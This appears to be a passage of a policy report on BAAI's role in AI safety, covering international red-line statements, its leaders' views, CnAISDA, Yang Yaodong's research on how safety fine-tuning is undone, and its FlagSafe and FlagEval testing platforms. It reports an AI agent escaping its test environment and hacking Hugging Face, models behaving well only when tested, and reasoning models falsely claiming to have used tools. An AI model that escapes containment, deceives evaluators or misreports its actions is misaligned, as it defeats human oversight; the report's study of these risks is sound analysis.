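BAAI may have been absent from Shanghai simply because the local partners there were two Shanghai institutes. But the United States had put BAAI on the Entity List four months earlier, which may have made people on either side more careful. Zhipu, which is also on the Entity List, had signatories in Beijing and Venice but none in Shanghai. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Zeng was also missing from the list of Shanghai signatories.

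Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only a few of the London signatories, none of them from BAAI. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), shows how quickly AI capabilities began to threaten the red line on cyberattacks. The signatories wrote that leading AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected terrorist groups and even individuals with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

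They also wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, requiring developers to test such systems and delay their release where necessary. They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. BAAI releases its main models with open weights, so such a rule could one day apply to it, although image and video models such as Emu are not the main concern.

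### Zhang, Huang and Wang

Zhang Hongjiang has spoken most openly about extreme risks. In March 2024 he called for every future AI model to pass a safety or security certification. According to Concordia AI, he also wanted at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending to go to safety, because AI could lead to human extinction. By comparison, he said, makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research money on safety. His proposed minimum was well below the one third in the statement he had signed that month. Zhang also supports open-source AI because he thinks outsiders can check it more easily.

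The headline of the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) quotes Zhang's view that AI systems "should never be able to deceive humans". Deception undermines the checks for other dangers. If a model can behave well whenever it is being tested, regulators cannot rely on those tests to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon.

By September 2026 Zhang thought that AI might already have crossed some red lines. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he described a July test in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He was less worried by the amount of damage than by the fact that nobody had designed the agent to do harm. He wanted developers to put more effort into testing models and less into making them more capable.

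Zhang did not expect countries or companies to restrain themselves, so he called for international supervision. He conceded that this would be harder than nuclear control, because satellites and seismic sensors can detect nuclear tests, while AI is software that companies all over the world are building. Zhang founded BAAI in Beijing, whose government wants the city to be a global centre for AI, but he still said, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival."

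Huang Tiejun's views are less clear. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, names him and Zhang among the senior BAAI figures who have expressed concern about extreme risks. By signing in Beijing, he endorsed the demand for human approval before an AI system improves itself. But he also believes that predicting the next token is the only universal route to general AI, and he wants BAAI to pursue it. These positions are consistent if people can keep control of what they build. Still, Huang puts more weight on building general AI than Zhang, who now wants to move effort away from making models more capable.

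Wang Zhongyuan signed the statements in Beijing and Venice, which puts him on record as taking catastrophic risks seriously. When BAAI presented its 2026 world model, he described much more ordinary dangers, such as a robot that fails to notice a hazard. Zhang's statements are a poor guide to BAAI's policy because he is now an investor with the title of founding chairman and can speak more freely than Wang, who runs an institute that has to deliver models.

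### The BAAI Conference

IAPS judged that BAAI's largest contribution to AI safety was probably its work on international cooperation rather than its technical research. Much of that work happens at its annual conference. The first, in 2019, included discussions of ethics and governance. The June 2023 conference had a forum on AI safety and alignment, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged Chinese researchers by video link to contribute to alignment. IAPS noted safety forums at both the 2023 and 2024 conferences, with speakers including Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

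These forums bring foreign safety researchers together with the people who build AI in China. At the 2024 conference, Wang discussed how to reach AGI with the heads of Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and ModelBest, four of China's leading AI start-ups. The conference also has political weight. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the 2025 opening, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

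AI safety was one of several themes at BAAI's 2026 conference, alongside world models, agents and robots, according to a press release, Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026). Another topic was "AI self-evolution", and 闫 reports that Andrew Barto called reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, central to building truly autonomous, self-improving systems. The red line that BAAI's leaders signed in 2024 does not forbid research on such systems if humans approve each step. Still, two years later, a speaker at their own conference described self-improvement as a goal. Whitfield Diffie was also optimistic and expected people and AI to understand each other better over time.

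### CnAISDA and the question of influence

In February 2025 BAAI became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network rather than a new agency. The organisers launched CnAISDA alongside an international AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two think tanks under the industry ministry.

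BAAI is not at the centre of CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a later piece by the same researchers, named seven of its leading figures. None represented BAAI, although Zeng was among them, representing the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that his new Beijing institute was not a member.

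There are good reasons to doubt that CnAISDA has much influence. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It represented China abroad but, unlike the British institute, did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained the priority at home. The same doubt applies to the dialogues, because a government can welcome their statements without acting on them.

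Defenders can reply that experts in China often influence policy as advisers, without formal power. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Concordia AI also reported that experts at a national laboratory in Beijing, writing about an earlier version of TC260's framework, quoted the Venice statement from the dialogues, which Zhang and Wang had signed. By September 2026, Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were warning about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

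This suggests the scientists' warnings are reaching people who draft and interpret policy. It does not show how much BAAI contributed, since Yao, Zeng and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan were making similar arguments from other institutions. BAAI's particular strength was bringing together foreign scientists, Chinese companies and city officials, and the Entity List has made that harder. Elmgren and colleagues expected the listing to have a "chilling effect" on such exchanges. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) also expected it to hinder cooperation between countries on AI's risks.

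BAAI can also contribute without foreign partners, by testing models and studying how they fail. Singer and colleagues count it among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but say the quality of such work in China is sometimes unclear.

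## BAAI's technical safety research, and how much of it there is

How much safety research BAAI does depends on whose work counts. Its own employees do some, mostly by testing models. Professors with a second post or a stipend at BAAI do much more, but in their university laboratories. If everything these professors publish counts, BAAI has one of the stronger safety groups in China. BAAI also runs a platform that collects safety work from other institutions.

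### Yang Yaodong's two posts

How much technical safety research BAAI does depends above all on Yang Yaodong, an alignment specialist. *Yaodong Yang*, the Berggruen Institute's profile of its former fellow, lists him as an assistant professor at Peking University and "Chief Scientist for LLM Safety" (large language model safety) at BAAI. BAAI therefore has a named head of safety research, but it is unclear when he took the post, how many BAAI employees work under him, or whether they form a separate centre.

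Yang leads a centre at Peking University. The university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* credits his team with several widely used datasets and training methods, and says he has raised more than 30 million yuan for research. It lists the sources as the national science foundation, the science ministry, city science commissions and joint laboratories with companies, and does not list BAAI.

Beijing's city government also put its official AI safety laboratory outside BAAI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, with two universities as partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment means aligning AI systems far more capable than people.

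### Why safety training wears off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known recent paper from Yang's group, examines why a model's good behaviour is so easy to undo. It won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. The paper lists only Peking University as an affiliation, so its link to BAAI is through Yang, who also holds a post there.

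Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Earlier researchers had found that a little more fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

The proposed explanation starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well, and training amounts to searching for the shortest code for all the training data.

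A model has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot fit everything perfectly. Large datasets make up most of the total length, and the shortest code favours them. Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller dose of later fine-tuning, D₃. Their main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The theorem applies when k is very large and l is very small. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a small amount of further fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

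Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the softer spring stretches further. In their version,

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL,

the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. ΔD_KL, the change in the statistical distance between the model's output and that dataset, plays the part of the stretch. Alignment data is the soft spring.

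One of the two predictions they tested was that a model should move back towards its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on instruction-following, truthfulness and safety data, and saved each model at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Going backwards produced the smaller training error in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to almost 0.1.

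The other prediction was that a more thoroughly aligned model's scores should drop faster when it is trained on bad examples. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The models with the most good training started with the best scores but dropped fastest, falling below the others before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

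The second experiment is stronger evidence than the first, where a smaller error might partly mean that earlier versions write more predictable answers, which any model would find easier to learn. The theory treats all the data as one pool, but developers train in stages, and the most recent stage can have a large effect for its size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they could not afford to test elasticity through a model's whole training. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and they did not test multimodal models, which BAAI now mostly builds.

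### Other work from Yang's group

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for training models on human preferences, with labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. The annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A single score would hide conflicts between the two. Clear instructions for forging a signature, for example, are helpful to the person asking but harmful to someone else.

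In *SafeMT* (2026), Zhu, Dai and colleagues tested 17 multimodal models on 10,000 conversations and found that the risk of a harmful answer rose as a conversation went on. A developer who tests only single questions will therefore probably overestimate how safe a model is.

Another 2026 paper from the group dealt with cultural bias. The researchers built AI agents that represented the values of different regions and had them negotiate until none could do better by changing its position alone. Fine-tuning models on records of the negotiations reduced a measure of cultural distance by 95.53 per cent in the best case. The work is more about whose values a model reflects than about catastrophic risks. One of the researchers has also interned at BAAI.

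This is substantial research, and BAAI can reasonably claim an association with it through Yang's title. But he would probably have done much of it without BAAI, since he has his own students, centre and grants at Peking University. BAAI's contribution would be clearer if it published what it pays for, such as computing time or salaries.

### Missing from a list of leading groups

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI tried to count the Chinese groups working on risks from the most advanced models. It collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 and looked at the last two or three authors listed on each, who usually direct the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was in that position on at least three papers.

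Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. The report names Yang's group at Peking University, Microsoft Research Asia, ByteDance and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory among them, but not BAAI. Concordia AI had co-hosted a safety forum at BAAI's conference the year before, so it is unlikely to have overlooked the institute.

The method puts BAAI at a disadvantage because it credits Yang's papers to his university and leaves out papers on smaller models and on protecting AI systems from theft or intrusion. Still, the result suggests that few senior researchers were leading safety work mainly under BAAI's name. That is a modest record for an institute with more than a hundred full-time staff, given that a single professor in China could qualify with three papers in about a year.

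The field has grown quickly since then. Concordia AI counted an average of 6 papers a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. It later counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The article adds that the research groups were still concentrated at universities. BAAI would have had to expand its safety work almost fourfold between early 2024 and April 2026 to keep its share.

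BAAI briefly mentioned AI safety on a slide it prepared for Premier Li Qiang. Concordia AI found no other reference to the subject in the public material on visits to AI laboratories by Li and the head of China's economic planning body in early 2024.

### FlagSafe and FlagEval

In May 2026 BAAI launched FlagSafe, a platform for research on the safety and security of large models. Its partners include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes three parts:

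- **Attack testing.** A red team looks for a model's failures by attacking it on purpose.
- **Defence.** A "blue team" develops protections, such as further training or filters that block harmful requests.
- **Model internals.** Researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. They need access to its parameters, hence the name "white box".

The parts could support one another. If a red team finds a kind of request that gets past a model's safeguards, the blue team can train a filter to catch it. Researchers who study the model's internals can then check whether the weakness is gone or only hidden by the filter. Work on internals would also fill a gap, since Concordia AI found in 2024 that Chinese researchers did relatively little of it on the most advanced models.

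The launch announcement calls FlagSafe the first platform to gather several research projects, but it names none of them and gives no results. Most of the research could therefore come from the partners, with BAAI providing the website, some coordination and its name. Jeff Ding had the same doubt about BAAI's work with Megvii in 2019. A shared platform can still be useful, because developers can find attacks and defences in one place instead of searching a dozen university websites, but not every project on it should be counted as BAAI research.

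FlagEval, which BAAI launched in 2023, is more clearly its own work. BAAI's staff use it to test and rank language and multimodal models from many developers. Most of the tests measure abilities such as reasoning, mathematics, coding and understanding images. Safety and values are one category among several, so they probably account for a small part of the testing, though the exact share is unclear.

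Some of FlagEval's findings bear on safety. In September 2025 its team reported on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models with open weights seemed easier to push into producing harmful material. Several leading models also wrote that they had searched the web or used a tool when they had no access to either. This would mislead anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning, even if the model was not trying to deceive. BAAI is better suited to this kind of testing than a company, which has an obvious interest in how its own and its rivals' models score.

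### Safety tests of BAAI's own models

BAAI has been less thorough with the models it builds. Its main published results for Emu3 and Emu3.5 measure performance. They do not show how often the models will produce a convincing fake photograph of a real person, which is a much more likely misuse of an image generator than help with a weapon. BAAI already has a testing platform and a chief scientist for safety, so adding such results should not take much extra work.

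Few Chinese developers publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. BAAI was not in the sample, but it should be able to do better, since a non-profit has less commercial reason to keep poor results secret.

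### Open weights

Testing before release matters most for open weights because nobody can recall them. If BAAI found a serious flaw in Emu3.5, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone could keep using the old one. Elasticity adds to the problem because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, and Ji and colleagues warn that better methods for reversing alignment would make safeguards much easier to remove.

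The closest BAAI's leaders have come to a reply is Zhang Hongjiang's view that open models are safer because outsiders can check them. Ji and colleagues' own research supports him. They needed models they could retrain and copies of TinyLlama from different points in its pretraining, and a company that offers only a chatbot provides neither. FlagSafe's work on model internals also requires access to the weights. Outside checks help people find flaws, but they don't fix the flawed copies already in use.

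China's government has had its own reasons to accept the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may have earned China some goodwill. Officials let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 openly. This could change for stronger models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce stricter rules for riskier ones. BAAI's embedding models would probably face few restrictions under such rules because they only help software find text. Its image and video models might face more, mainly because they could be used for forgery.

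Developers also have options between full release and none. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could all reduce the danger. A developer can release a model in stages, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and watch for problems before publishing the weights.

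It can also remove dangerous material before pretraining. If a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, the effect of removing this material should last longer than the effect of teaching the model to refuse afterwards. Ji and colleagues consider the approach effective but expensive.

BAAI could filter the data for any model it trains from scratch, such as Emu3. It has less control over the training data for Emu3.5, which started from Qwen3, because Alibaba had already chosen Qwen3's training text.
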